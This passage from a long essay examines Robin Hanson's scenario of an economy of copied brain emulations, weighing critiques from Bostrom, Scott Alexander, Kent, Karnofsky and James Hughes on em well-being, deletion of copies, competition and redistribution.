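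But employers select for good work and willingness to do it for low pay, not for happiness, and the 1994 essay described the winners as people "who value life even when life is hard". Someone can value a life without enjoying it. A reader argued in a letter on the blog Astral Codex Ten that evolution has wired humans to care about survival even under great duress, so a suicidal person's well-being is probably far below zero. The reader meant this as a defence of the repugnant conclusion, since a life just above zero would then be pretty decent. But if people become suicidal only far below zero, many who want to go on living must be below zero too. Several rounds of copying the most willing workers would widen the gap between wanting to live and having a good life.

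Hanson's case depends on what well-being is. If it is getting what one wants, his case is strong, because ems who want the lives they lead have what they want. If it is how life feels, he has to rely on the claim that productive people are happier. That pattern comes from humans, most of whom have evenings and weekends off, and it may not hold for ems who have less free time.

Memory could also make ems' reports of life satisfaction misleading. Slate Star Codex describes a hypothetical em that spends every day on holiday. Each morning its employer makes a thousand copies of it, works them for twenty-four hours and deletes them. Any copy asked about its life would truthfully describe a long holiday, leaving out nearly all the working days, which make up 1,000 of every 1,001 days that the em and its copies live through.

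Hanson allows for tweaks to em minds, and the same reviewer expected a switch for the brain's reward centre to become nearly universal once it took only a line of code. An employer who held that switch could make a worker content with anything, and the worker's contentment would then mainly reflect how the employer had set the switch. But the pleasure might still be real, so the reviewer conceded that it is hard to argue on utilitarian grounds with a world of people who are happy to work eighteen hours a day. The objection is that we also value other things, and may defend them even if they are provincial and arbitrary. Bostrom (2004) had already worried in *The Future of Human Evolution* that competition could strip such things away.

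Hanson can answer with his assumption that engineers will understand too little of the brain to change it much, which makes a fully rewired workforce unlikely early on. The assumption does less to rule out a reward switch, which the reviewer pointed out is possible with present-day brain surgery.

### The end of a spur

If ending a spur kills somebody, the em world contains more killing than any society in history. Hanson expects ems to treat it as mere forgetting. In the book, he compares ems to software, where erasing the last copy may be an enormous loss but erasing a typical copy is a very small one. A reviewer quoted the comparison in Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* and asked, "Really?" The reviewer argued that each spur is a fully aware mind with its own identity and might well resist.

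Parfit's work on personal identity gives Hanson some support. In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2019) summarises Parfit's view that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, the overlap of memories and thoughts between a person now and a person later. Parfit thought that splitting into two people would be about as good as ordinary survival, even though neither would strictly be the original. If an em makes a spur at nine o'clock and the spur ends at ten, the original still has everything the spur had at nine. Only an hour of thoughts and memories is lost, much as when someone forgets a party.

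But by ten o'clock the spur may have formed a plan or changed its mind about a friend, and nobody will carry that on. On Parfit's reasoning, this loss grows with time, from small after an hour to serious after a year, and there is no moment at which forgetting turns into death. His reasoning is therefore a fairly good defence of short spurs but a poor defence of long ones.

It is also hard to reconcile with what Hanson told Hughes. If copies diverge quickly enough to count as separate people when we add up the good in the world, it seems they should also count as separate people when their employers delete them. He could reply that copies become separate people within a few months but not within an hour. Or he could rely on the total view alone. When a spur ends, another can use its hardware, so an hour of one decent life replaces an hour of another. The total good is the same whether we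 call the ending a death or a lapse of memory. This second reply will persuade only people who think killing is wrong solely because of the well-being it destroys.

Consent may make a difference. Anonymous readers argued about it on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. One objected that an original who agreed to the copying would have consented to making a copy, not to being one, and might then relax on an island while the copy did the drudgery. Another answered that no child consents to being born, whereas an em's own mind agreed to the copying moments before the split.

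The second reader has a point, but only if the em understood what it was agreeing to. An em that makes a thousand spurs should expect, in effect, to wake up as one of them. An em that accepts this has agreed to the spur's short life, whereas no child agreed to be born. Its agreement means much less if it expected to be the one on the island.

### A thousand copies of Alice

Even if every em is happy and no spur minds ending, a trillion lives copied from a thousand people may be worth less than a trillion distinct lives. Kent tests this by imagining Alice, who is twenty-one and terminally ill. Doctors can scan her brain and let her live out a good life as an emulation, sealed off from the world. They can run that life many times, with every Alice seeing and doing exactly the same things and none knowing about the others. Or they can scan other dying patients, equally admirable, and give each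 of them one life.

Kent describes two intuitions about the repeated lives. Replication futility, as he calls it, holds that running Alice's life again adds no value. The weaker intuition, replication inferiority, holds that it adds less than somebody else's life would. He finds it hard to escape the feeling that creating a universe with a billion identical Alices is less good than creating one with a billion different people. He then imagines that the Alices differ only by a few flickering pixels in their vision. Such tiny differences can hardly make up for the lost value, so any reduction in value for identical lives must also apply to nearly identical ones.

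However, scanning one person and making many copies costs less than scanning many people, so a planner whose only goal was as many happy lives as possible would find the human who is easiest to emulate and run just copies of that person. Employers in the em market do something similar because they want good workers. Kent suggests that his argument may also avoid the repugnant conclusion, if lives that are barely worth living are all drab in much the same way.

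Under the harshest version of this argument, each of the thousand clans in the invented comparison would count as one life. At 2 points per life, the clans would add 2,000 points to a human total of 500 billion. That is still a gain, since discounting a good life never makes its value negative, but a very small harm to the humans would cancel it.

But most ems are much less alike than the Alices. Copies of the contract lawyer draft different contracts and make different friends. They remember the same past, but it happened only once, so nobody has to count it again for each copy. The discount matters more for teams that employers copy together and set to the same routine work, and for a spur that starts each day from the same saved mental state.

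### Who else would welcome it

Writers who praise digital minds often share some of Hanson's premises without endorsing his economy. *The Triumph of Humanity Chart*, a post by an effective altruist, redraws a graph of world poverty to show people in extreme poverty in purple instead of red, because "their existence is not bad". Hanson would agree, but the post celebrates the growing number of people who have escaped that poverty. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider digital minds with superhumanly strong claims to resources, whereas Hanson's workers can barely pay for their own hardware.

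Holden Karnofsky has drawn on Hanson's *The Age of Em* more than any other longtermist. Much of his essay *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* comes from the book, which he calls unusual and fascinating, but he doesn't expect a real world of digital people to have much in common with the one Hanson describes. He thinks such a world could be very good or very bad, depending on how it starts. In the good version, digital people have human rights, disease, violence and material poverty are gone, and society has the patience to become wiser before it makes any permanent decisions. In the bad version, whoever owns a server can do as they like with the people on it.

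Hanson's ems would have much of what Karnofsky hopes for, including freedom from hunger and illness. But Karnofsky notes that digital people would still need one material thing, the computing power to run, and ems have to work for it, perhaps twelve hours a day. Karnofsky also imagines temporary copies, but his finish their task and retire to "a nice virtual life" at a slow speed, while Hanson expects many of his, which he calls spurs, to end.

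All of this also assumes that digital people have experiences. *p zombie universe another x risk* argues that if they don't, letting them populate the galaxy would be an existential catastrophe. On the invented scale, a trillion ems without experiences would add no value, and any humans they displaced would be a pure loss.

None of these writers endorses an economy in which most people earn little more than it costs to run them. Bayesian Investor thought the utilitarian argument for creating more happy ems deserved more respect and more detailed analysis, but stopped short of agreeing with it. A few anonymous commenters on Hanson's blog defended free copying outright. Apart from them, only Hanson comes close to endorsing such an economy, and he denies that he is advocating it.

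Even the total view supports Hanson's case for leaving wages alone only if the ems are happy. In the lawyer example, free copying ends with 13.6 million em lawyers earning $11,000 each, while a limit of five million would keep their pay at $30,000. Leaving aside what clients would lose, the limit produces more total well-being if it makes each life at least 2.7 times as good. An em at 2, barely glad to be alive, would have to reach about 5.5, which an extra $19,000 a year might easily achieve. An em already at 60 would have to reach more than 160. A person can therefore accept the repugnant conclusion, as Hanson does, and still want to limit copying if life at the wage floor is only just worth living.

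## Longtermists who treat the scenario as a warning

A limit on copying would protect ems' pay, but it wouldn't settle what sort of minds earn it. Hanson expects competition to favour people who like to work, whereas Nick Bostrom doubted that it would keep favouring people at all. In his 2004 essay "The Future of Human Evolution", Bostrom cites Hanson and accepts that copied minds would compete hard, but draws a far gloomier conclusion. He wrote it before the word "longtermism" existed, but longtermists now ask the same question, whether anything worth caring about will last into the far future.

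### Two ways for evolution to go wrong

Bostrom disputed the idea that evolution tends towards higher and more valuable forms of life. Evolution produced minds like ours because creatures with such minds left more descendants than their rivals. If other designs do better in future, he argued, the result could be "the gradual elimination of all forms of being that we care about", even as technology advances.

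In his first scenario, uploads can connect parts of their minds to parts of other minds. An upload that is bad at arithmetic hires an arithmetic module when it has accounts to do. Later it hires a module to put its thoughts into words, and then an executive module to inspect its goals and run its personal life. Each purchase makes the upload more efficient but replaces a little more of its original mind. Eventually the economy may consist of specialised modules trading with one another, with nobody left who experiences anything.

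In the second scenario, which he called "all work and no fun", minds stay whole and conscious but lose whatever is not profitable, which could include humour, love, games, art, friendship and parenting. People enjoy these things because enjoying them helped their ancestors, but it may not help an upload. The most profitable activity might be ceaseless, repetitive work for tiny gains in output.

Small differences are enough to cause this. Suppose two groups of clans start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and doubles its wealth every month, while the other spends a tenth of what it could reinvest on music and friendship, so its wealth grows about a tenth more slowly. After two years, roughly the length of Hanson's em era, the second group's share of the total has fallen from half to 16 per cent, even though nobody has attacked it or taken anything from it. If it spends three tenths,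 its share falls below 1 per cent.

### A singleton to change the rules

Bostrom's remedy was to change what competition rewards. A government could tax the minds that only work and subsidise the others. In the invented example, a 10% tax on what the work-only minds reinvest would keep the two groups' shares equal.

A levy of that size is modest, but everyone would have to pay it. A state that imposed it alone would fall behind states that did not, and a single untaxed clan could in time outgrow all the rest. Bostrom concluded that, under some conditions, only worldwide coordination would work. This would require what he calls a singleton, a single decision-making body at the highest level of world order that can prevent threats to its rule. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could let many different groups live as they pleased, as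 long as it controlled the few kinds of competition that cause the harm.

Bostrom acknowledged the obvious danger of this remedy ten years later. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he wrote that what happens under a singleton depends almost entirely on its values, so the outcome could be very good or very bad.

### Hanson's economy in *Superintelligence*

Most of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is about a single machine taking over the world. One chapter considers "multipolar" outcomes, in which many powerful agents compete, and it begins with Hanson's economy of light regulation, secure property and cheap digital minds. Bostrom credits Hanson with pioneering work on this scenario. *Superintelligence 17*, a post for an online reading group on the book, calls Hanson perhaps the loudest proponent of the view that multipolar outcomes are likelier than control by a single agent.

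Bostrom agrees with Hanson that wages would fall to the cost of running a machine, and uses the history of the horse to illustrate what this could mean for humans. Carriages and ploughs made horses more useful, but then cars and tractors replaced them, and their number in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. Unlike horses, humans own capital and can vote themselves a share of the proceeds. He thinks growth would be so fast that one country could support every human on Earth with the proportion of its income that many countries now spend on foreign aid.

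Generosity of this kind is harder to sustain among beings that can copy themselves. Bostrom imagines some clans that spend their inheritance, some that multiply until their members are destitute, and some that have fewer offspring than they could support, so each member grows richer. If a government takes from the careful clans to rescue members of the others, who never chose to be born poor, the fast-multiplying clans can multiply further. In the limit, everyone is equally poor. Private property would protect the careful clans, so in this model Bostrom's warning applies to simple redistribution as well as to free markets.

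Bostrom also doubts that higher pay would necessarily help the workers. Owners would profit most from what he calls "voluntary slaves", who gladly work for subsistence and hand back anything extra. Suppose a law guaranteed the em lawyer from the earlier example $30,000 a year, when running her costs $10,000. An investor could look for a lawyer who would return the other $20,000. Few humans would do this for an employer, though some give a great deal to a church or a cause. But because ems can be copied, a few willing people would be enough. Bostrom goes beyond Hanson in assuming that engineers have largely perfected the shaping of motives.

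The typical worker he describes lives much like a Hansonian spur. The em wakes remembering years of training, a first-class result, a holiday, a good night's sleep and a rousing speech. It works with great enthusiasm for a day, and then its employer erases it and starts a fresh copy. The prospect of erasure doesn't trouble it much, because employers select workers who don't mind.

### Whether efficient work would be enjoyable

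Hanson defends the em world partly by observing that productive people tend to be happy. In a passage headed *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, Bostrom considers similar evidence and sets most of it aside. People around the world rate their happiness at 3.1 on average on a scale from 1 to 4, but ems are software, so their owners could adjust their moods directly. Owners would choose whichever mood produced the most work, so whether ems were happy would depend on whether happiness made them more productive.

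Bostrom suggests that ems might not be cheerful. Cheerfulness may have spread among our ancestors because it impressed other people, by showing that a person was healthy and well liked. An employer who can inspect a worker's records doesn't need that display, and might prefer an anxious worker who makes fewer mistakes. Bostrom imagines someone running on a steep treadmill, with 49 years until their next break, which will also be their death. But he also imagines ems working in mountaintop palaces in a state of "joyful eagerness", and says that if this is the most productive mood, the em era could be "quite paradisiacal". He offers neither picture as a forecast, and claims only that nobody knows the bad one to be false.

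Art might survive for a similar reason to cheerfulness, as an expensive way of showing off, unless audits prove wealth more cheaply. A reader of *Superintelligence 17* objected that audits already exist, and asked why men don't court women by showing them an accountant's certificate. One reply was that the first man to try it would look odd. That might slow a change in custom, but it gives little assurance about minds that live through a thousand years for each of ours.

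Because of this uncertainty, Bostrom wants somebody to be able to step in if things go badly. He also suggests that minds whose lives have become worse than nothing should at least be able to choose to end them. Both proposals make sense as insurance, even for someone who thinks Hanson is probably right that the em world would turn out well.

The chapter then returns to the modules Bostrom discussed in 2004. Bostrom compares uploads that insist on doing their own thinking to people who knit their own cardigans, and expects them to be gradually outcompeted until separate minds dissolve into an "algorithmic soup". But he allows, in Hanson's favor, that a mathematics module may work well only with a language module that fits it, in which case the most efficient bundle of modules might be about the size of a human mind.

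Bostrom uses Hanson's scenario first as a conditional forecast of wages and population, and then as a warning about what happens to the workers. In 2004 he feared a world with nothing in it but work. His thought experiment in *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom 2024) supposes instead that the arrival of machine intelligence goes well. Nobody's labour is needed, human nature has become entirely malleable, and the difficulty is to say what people should live for. Bostrom doesn't withdraw his earlier warning in the book, because he assumes there that the transition has already succeeded.

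### Why competition would stop at people

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, highly recommended *The Age of Em*, but his main complaint was that it is not weird enough. Hanson's ems live in hot towers at a thousand times human speed, but they still fall in love, form clans and go on holiday. Alexander suspected that Hanson had kept them human because stories need characters, the same reason *Star Wars* has human pilots in its starfighters.

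Alexander illustrated the argument with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and the battery ends up in a car that takes a child to football. Then an algorithm replaces the inventor, robots replace the workers and a program replaces the chief executive, each because it is cheaper. Banks run by other programs take over the shares, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to more factories. The company is as busy as before, but its work no longer benefits anyone. Alexander called an economy of such companies the Ascended Economy, a name he took from his reading of the philosopher Nick Land, who by Alexander's account welcomes the prospect.

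Alexander placed the em world partway along a line from the present to this economy. Ems have already lost their bodies and ordinary parenthood. Losing leisure would move them further along, and having their minds edited would move them further still. Hanson allows that ems might find ways to suppress their sexual desires, and Alexander replied that a high dose of a common antidepressant does that now. Stimulants worried him more, because their drawbacks are mostly addiction and harm to health, which matter little to a worker with a saved backup and no body. If an em lawyer began to daydream about philosophy, her employer could raise the dose. He saw "almost no interesting difference" between a world full of such workers and one full of robots.

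In the review, Alexander also resists Hanson's advice to see the future as its inhabitants would. He thinks that people who promise to accept whatever their descendants value are usually picturing values slightly more progressive than their own, and he credits Hanson with describing a future that would upset even them. But he objects that *Brave New World* also has low crime, plentiful food and full employment, and that dystopian fiction exists to show that people want other things too.

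Alexander wasn't sure that the Ascended Economy would be worse than the em economy. If its workers had no experiences, or permanently pleasant ones, he thought it could be morally neutral. Biological humans might live beside it in something like Amish communities, living off their investments. The harm would then be the better future that never happened, which Bostrom also counts as an enormous loss.

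### An economy with no customers

Many readers asked who would buy the batteries. Alexander answered in Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?*, where he imagined one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to dig up steel. The two could trade and expand forever without serving anyone else. He also cited a real loop that formed by accident, in which two bidding programs pushed the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million.

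Alexander then largely conceded the readers' point. The first companies have to sell to humans, the next sell to those companies, and so on, so every firm serves people directly or indirectly unless a closed loop forms by accident. Humans are also the original shareholders. He still worried that small errors accumulate. If each of a hundred layers of companies passed on 99 per cent of the purpose of the layer before it, to take an invented figure, only 37 per cent would be left. As a real example, he cited a plan to spend millions of dollars on floating platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders could exploit tiny signal delays between the two markets, and he wasn't sure whose needs that would serve.

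This concession weakens the review, but less than it might seem to, because most customers in the em world are ems. The lawyer in the wage example spends $10,000 of her $11,000 on keeping herself running, so most of her demand is already for the means of doing more work. She could spend the remaining $1,000 on something she enjoys, but competition puts pressure on that amount.

Alexander also worried in the post that automated companies would be hard to regulate. Companies already search for loopholes in the law, and very intelligent automated ones would be better at finding them. A government would have to make sure the companies had decent goals to begin with, which turns a political problem into an unsolved technical one. His example was a taxi service that exists only as software, takes payment in cryptocurrency and has no office to raid.

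Alexander ended by saying that he did not expect any of this, because a superintelligence would probably emerge from a laboratory before such an economy could form. His follow-up is therefore a thought experiment that keeps Hanson's other assumptions but removes the humanlike workers. The review comes closer to a warning, since he believed that if ems arrived, employers would drug and edit them until they were "effectively inhuman".

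### Hanson's defence of the human mind

Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He was pleased that Alexander accepted nearly everything in the book about what ems would do, and said he himself had less expertise on whether the result would be good. But he thought Alexander had too little respect for how well human minds work. Each part of the mind is there because it helped somebody compete, so he expected engineers to repair and reuse the parts instead of throwing most of them away.

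Breaks make people more productive, and the gain doesn't seem to depend much on their motivation. People whose minds wander neglect the task in front of them but notice hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who attend only to their tasks often lose out to colleagues who understand office politics and build relationships, which love and sex help to form. Hanson therefore could not see thoughtless workers being the most productive in the early em era.

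Hanson also accused Alexander of valuing only leisure. Alexander had a demanding full-time job and still wrote long, careful essays, which made him the sort of person an em economy would copy. Many of the people we most admire are workaholics, so Hanson could not believe we would find nothing to value in hard-working ems.

The last argument doesn't fully address Alexander's fear, which was of people who could think of nothing except the task at hand. He wrote his essays outside his job as a psychiatrist, and an employer who wanted only that job done might have used the stimulant to stop him writing them.

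The argument about breaks and wandering minds is better, and it also counts against Bostrom's modules, because a brain that nobody understands well enough to redesign can't easily be sold in pieces. But it gives us reason to expect leisure and love to survive only while they are profitable. A reader replied to Hanson that an em which did the same work on 10 per cent less computing power could take over a whole industry, so searching for such improvements would be very profitable. In the em lawyer's trade, a saving of that size would be worth $1,000 a year on each copy, as much as she has left after paying for her hardware. Across 13.6 million working copies, that comes to $13.6 billion a year.

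Hanson's reply is most convincing about the start of the emulation era. He offered no long-term assurances and agreed that it is reasonable to worry about what we will lose. Bostrom's warning is about the long term, so the two disagree less about it than their tone suggests.

### The dangers of the remedy

They disagree much more about whether anyone should try to stop the process. Hanson and Hughes argued over a milder form of control in their 2006 exchange. Hanson said that keeping upload wages high would require population controls "far more Draconian than those in China today". He said that preventing uploads' values from evolving would also require limiting how many copies anyone could make of each person. He presented these as hard facts about the scenario and denied that he was telling people to trust political elites.

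Hanson's 2021 attack on the long reflection extends the argument to humanity's values in general. He argued that many small, individually harmless choices add up within a few decades to changes that are impractical to reverse. Keeping the future open while people deliberate would therefore mean policing such choices everywhere, which is much more intrusive than preventing a nuclear war. He doubted that a government with that much power would ever give it up.

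Bostrom and Hanson agree that unrestrained competition tends towards subsistence, and that only something like a world government (a "singleton") could prevent this for good. Bostrom sees that as a reason to want a singleton, at least under some conditions, while Hanson sees it as a reason to get used to competition. Each can object that the other risks a permanent mistake. A bad singleton might last for ever, because a singleton can by definition prevent threats to its rule. If competition eliminated minds that care about love or music, the loss might also be permanent, because nobody would be left who wanted to reverse it.

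Hanson's doubts about control also raise a question about his own scenario, which needs somebody to enforce contracts and protect property. Carl Shulman pressed him on this in a 2008 post, "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", part of a debate that Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues later collected as a book. Shulman pointed out that ems who rent their hardware would face deletion whenever a slightly more productive competitor outbid them. They would have good reason to rebel, and they would vastly outnumber the humans whose savings they were supposed to respect. Shulman warns that the em economy might not be stable, whereas Bostrom and Alexander worry about what happens if it lasts.

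### Later longtermists

More recent longtermist writing has tended to borrow from Hanson without adopting his whole economy. Karnofsky is the clearest example. His essay on digital people is a thought experiment with a warning, and he warns more about the power of whoever owns the servers than about low wages.

MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future* is concerned less with the em economy than with the risk that one set of values could take permanent control too early. His *Better Futures* essays of 2025 argue that a civilisation could avoid every catastrophe and still achieve only a small part of what was possible. A world of contented ems earning just enough to keep running would be a natural test of that idea. Under the total view, it might contain far more well-being than the present and still fall far short of a world with the same computers and more varied and leisurely lives.

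## The social-democratic objection that politics has been left out

James Hughes, the bioethicist who questioned Hanson about the repugnant conclusion, is also a sociologist on the democratic left. He objected that nobody in Hanson's scenario gets to vote on whether it happens. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), which argues that democracies should both welcome and regulate human enhancement, he called Hanson's 1994 upload essay a "dismal, elitist utopia" and wrote that it repeated Marx's vision of universal misery, "but this time in the Matrix".

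Hanson didn't come across the passage until March 2006. He posted a point-by-point reply on a transhumanist mailing list that he knew Hughes read, and the two argued there into April. A journal that Hughes edited printed the exchange in 2007, with closing remarks from both men and comments from two outsiders.

### Hughes's case

Hughes summarised the essay as describing a vast population of uploads who work for the price of electricity and disk space and are ruled by a very few successful uploads. He wrote that Hanson dismissed redistribution because the economic benefits of an unfettered transition would be so large. Hughes apologised in the emails for his polemical tone, but he stood by the accusation and added to it.

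Hughes's main complaint was that the model had no place for democratic choice. He had recently heard Hanson present a version of it in Oxford, and said that Hanson had mentioned no political remedy for general unemployment. Hughes thought most people had little confidence that they would gain from a boom that made their work worthless. Although he owned mutual funds himself, he still felt that "unaccountable elites" were deciding his future.

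Democracies have changed the terms of work before, and Hughes suggested laws that could do so again. Nobody could work more than 50 hours a week, even if everyone took modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake. Employers could not use drugs or chips to make workers loyal. Uploads would have to spend at least 30 per cent of their computing time on unpaid personal enrichment.

The last of these laws could give ems leisure without reducing their numbers, as long as every clan obeyed it and clients did not cut their spending. The em lawyer in the earlier example earns $11,000 a year and costs $10,000 to run. If she would otherwise have worked the whole time, the law raises the price of a full year's legal work to about $15,700, because clients also have to pay for her free hours. If clients still spend $150 billion a year, they get 30 per cent less work, but that money still supports the same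 13.6 million lawyers at the same pay.

Hughes also thought that Hanson accepted redistribution only as a concession to unrest. Hanson recommends taxing uploads if politicians are "forced to act by their constituents", and writes in his abstract that people could do better by accepting uploads, "or at worse taxing them". Hughes wanted equality and social security to be essential parts of the plan.

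Hughes also objected to Hanson's account of selection. Falling wages would favour capable people willing to work for little, and the losers would include any upload who wanted a union or a minimum wage. Hughes asked how this differed from social Darwinism, the doctrine that competition rightly weeds out the weak. He argued that Hanson wrongly treated the traits that succeed as something a society cannot change.

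Finally, Hughes did not believe the essay was only a forecast. Hanson had given it the subtitle "The crack of a future dawn" and was plainly excited by what he described. Hughes called him "about as non-normative as Karl Marx in Das Kapital". In Hughes's view, both writers explain how the system works, say where it must lead and promise that it will end well, so the reader can only go along or be left behind. A forecast that leaves out the alternatives can work as advocacy even if the author never recommends anything.

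### Why Hanson started with light regulation

Hanson replied that Hughes was acting "more like a politician than a scholar", judging the essay by its general drift instead of its words. He had argued that uploads would be cheaper than humans, not more capable. He had not mentioned a ruling elite or gross domestic product, which Hughes called the sole measure of Hanson's utopia.

Hanson mainly defended his lightly regulated baseline as standard practice among economists, who then vary it to see what different policies would do. Someone studying rent control, for instance, first works out what rents would be without it. Hanson also argued that the further a law pushes wages from their unregulated level, the more people gain by evading it, so a government needs to know that level before it can estimate how much policing the law would take.

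Hanson had considered the regulation of uploads in 1994, but found the subject messy and left most of it out. He told Hughes that taking no position on a policy was different from opposing it. In his closing remarks he added that, by the same reasoning, his silence on racism, sexism and animal rights would make him a racist, a sexist and a torturer of animals.

Hanson also denied being a libertarian, though he conceded that some of his colleagues might be. He said that in most of his lectures he described regulation and redistribution as desirable and inevitable. Hughes had taken Hanson's work on "idea futures", markets in which people bet on the results of policies, as a sign that he wanted to replace democratic debate. Hanson answered that such markets are a way to choose regulations and can favour more or fewer of them. He was also a fan of the political scientist James Fishkin's experiments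 in deliberative democracy. He thought the political right had as much to dislike in his scenario as the left, since the emulation society might have far more men than women and almost no children.

The defence justifies starting with light regulation as the simplest case, but it is less convincing as a reason to expect light regulation. In his own essay, Hanson expected voters who already resented foreign competition to be much angrier about "machine-people", and warned that governments might forbid uploading or restrict copying.

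Hanson's scenario also relies on more law than the phrase "low regulation" suggests, though not the laws Hughes wanted. Hanson's promise that ordinary humans could get richer depends on uploads repaying the loans that created them. He suggested that lenders might refuse to lend to any upload whose fellow copies had defaulted on purpose, or might lend to a whole family of copies at once, and noted that the law would have to allow this.

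### Who counts as poor

Hanson repeatedly asked Hughes whom he would take money from and whom he would give it to. People in the upload world may be human or upload, rich or poor, and copied many times or only a few, which makes eight classes. Hughes replied, "Rich to Poor will do nicely thank you," regardless of whether people were human or upload or how many copies they had.

But it isn't obvious who the poor are. Highly copied uploads have the lowest individual incomes but belong to the richest clans in the world. Humans have much higher incomes than uploads but need far more to live on, so many of them are poorer relative to their needs. A few humans with rare talents might earn good wages while owning nothing else, and Hanson wasn't sure whether to call them rich. He also counted the uploads that a limit on copying would prevent from existing, which only makes sense on his view that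 possible people matter.

For this reason, Hanson added a footnote to his 1994 proposal to tax uploads, saying that the tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich if one counted each copy separately. In an invented example, a government taxes each of a trillion ems $100 a year and divides the money equally among ten billion humans, so each human receives $10,000 a year.

| Person | Income before | Tax or payment | Income after | Cost of living |
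|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em lawyer | $11,000 | −$100 | $10,900 | $10,000 |
| Human with investments | $40,000 | +$10,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Human with nothing | $0 | +$10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

The em loses a tenth of what she had left after paying for her hardware. A human who was already comfortable gets a quarter more income, but one who had nothing still can't afford to live. Although a single em would struggle to pay, her clan could do so easily. If the trillion ems belong to a thousand clans of equal size, each clan takes in $11 trillion a year.

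Hanson developed the point in *Em Redistribution*, a blog post from his last weeks of work on *The Age of Em*. A redistribution system that compared only individual incomes would move money from humans to ems, because typical ems are financially poorer than the poorest humans. It would also favour the descendants of the most successful people, because few humans give rise to a large clan, and the members of those clans are the ones living near subsistence.

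However, his comparison with the poorest humans holds only for humans who have some income. A person who lived on wages and owned nothing has no income once ems take the jobs, and so is poorer than any working em. Hughes was mainly worried about people like this, and helping them would cost little. If one human in ten has nothing, paying each of them $20,000 a year takes $20 from each em, a fifth of the tax in the table.

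So a government could rescue destitute humans despite the puzzle about who is poor. The puzzle is a much bigger obstacle to Hughes's larger aim of a roughly equal society. Under his rule, the human with investments would also have to support the em lawyer. If clans could copy freely, they might respond by making more lawyers, leaving less aid for each recipient. Hughes therefore needed to limit copying before redistributing to ems, and he accepted this. He said that controlling the reproduction of uploads made perfect sense, because the right to reproduce has to be balanced against other rights.

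He found the question of clans harder. Liberal democracy, he wrote, rests on the useful myth that each person is a separate, continuous individual, and copying would undermine it. He wondered whether a legislature might need two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies, but he said he didn't know and found the prospect very troubling.

### What they conceded, and what Brin made of it

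By the end of the exchange, Hughes had conceded several points. He was "delighted" to hear that Hanson wasn't a libertarian, and he accepted Hanson's assurance that his focus had been academic, though he still doubted that the essay was free of advocacy. He agreed that laws that greatly raised upload wages would reduce the number of uploads. Both men thought such laws would require global governance, since employers could otherwise move to places without them.

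Hughes also agreed that humans who refused to become uploads would have a weaker claim to help. He compared them to people who chose to remain disabled in a future where medicine could restore sight or repair a spine. He thought the moral case for accommodating such people at work would be weaker. The comparison is harsh, particularly if uploading requires a scan that destroys the brain.

Hanson conceded that the scenario was scary and its consequences momentous. He also said that his essay had not discussed inequality among uploads or among humans. It had considered only redistribution from uploads to humans, which he now described as an "unfortunate but perhaps politically necessary transfer from poor to rich". That description rather supports Hughes's charge that Hanson had accepted the tax grudgingly, although he was reluctant out of sympathy for the uploads.

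The science-fiction novelist David Brin, whom the journal invited to comment, thought Hanson and Hughes should each have tried to restate the other's position before attacking it. He mostly sided with Hanson on method. He wrote that rushing to prescribe remedies after a crude first analysis was "precisely the sin of Karl Marx", which turned Hughes's comparison against him. But Brin mistakenly attributed Hughes's complaint about unaccountable elites to Hanson.

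Brin disagreed with Hanson about what should follow the analysis. He compared the upload world to the early sea, where creatures produced vast numbers of offspring and predators soon evolved to eat them. On land, a more complex environment eventually favored parents who put more effort into raising a few young. Brin suggested that whoever owned the computers could tax rapid copying, or make the virtual world complex enough to favor careful upbringing. This is closer to what Hughes had asked for, because it treats the conditions of competition as something people can design. But it assumes that the owners would want to spend money to make their workers' world less efficient.

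### Protecting people who lose their wages

Both men thought that most humans would be unable to live on their wages, and they disagreed mainly about what should replace those wages. Hughes supported a basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. In his book *Robot*, the roboticist Hans Moravec had similarly proposed extending Social Security, the American public pension, to the whole population as robots took over the work.

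Hanson relied more on ownership. He advised his readers in 1994 to diversify their assets, and he also suggested that people might trade a fraction of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. A young lawyer, for example, could sign over 10 per cent of her lifetime earnings to a fund in return for a stake in the whole economy. She would then still own something if em lawyers took her job. Hughes called universal share ownership a minimal-state solution, but said he would welcome it if Hanson meant giving mutual fund shares to everyone in both rich and poor countries.

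Owning even a little would matter a great deal in an economy that grew as fast as Hanson expects. A $1,000 fund that doubled only every two months would be worth $64,000 after a year. A person with nothing to invest would still have nothing after that year, and would need food in the meantime.

Hanson has also proposed insurance against a sudden loss of most jobs to machines. In *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, he calls this the most obviously helpful policy response to the possibility of advanced AI, and says he has yet to persuade anyone who worries about AI to pursue it. Most people own little besides their ability to earn wages, so if jobs suddenly disappeared, they might starve without insurance or charity. Because an insurer would face claims from almost everyone at once, it would need to hold assets that rose in value when machines replaced workers, such as shares in the companies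 that made the machines.

Buying insurance and trading wages for shares both require people to act in advance. Hughes asked Hanson to consider the future from the point of view of the billions who live on a few dollars a day, and they could hardly afford a premium. A basic income would reach them only if their own government had something to tax, but Hanson expects the em economy to be concentrated in a few cities. Giving everyone shares beforehand avoids both problems, although somebody would have to pay for the shares, and people in urgent need might sell them too early.

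*Em Redistribution* raises the possibility that governments would encourage or even require aid recipients to become ems, because ems are so much cheaper to support. People who doubt that an em would still be them would have to accept what they regard as their own death to meet this condition.

### How the charges fare against the 1994 essay

The essay doesn't support the claim that a few uploads would rule the rest. Hanson wrote that strong hierarchies might develop, and that some uploads might be "gods" compared with others, but he was discussing differences in speed and bodies, not government. The charge of social Darwinism also fails if it means he thought the losers deserved to lose. He predicted selection without praising it, and said he did not advocate using drugs or torture to speed it up.

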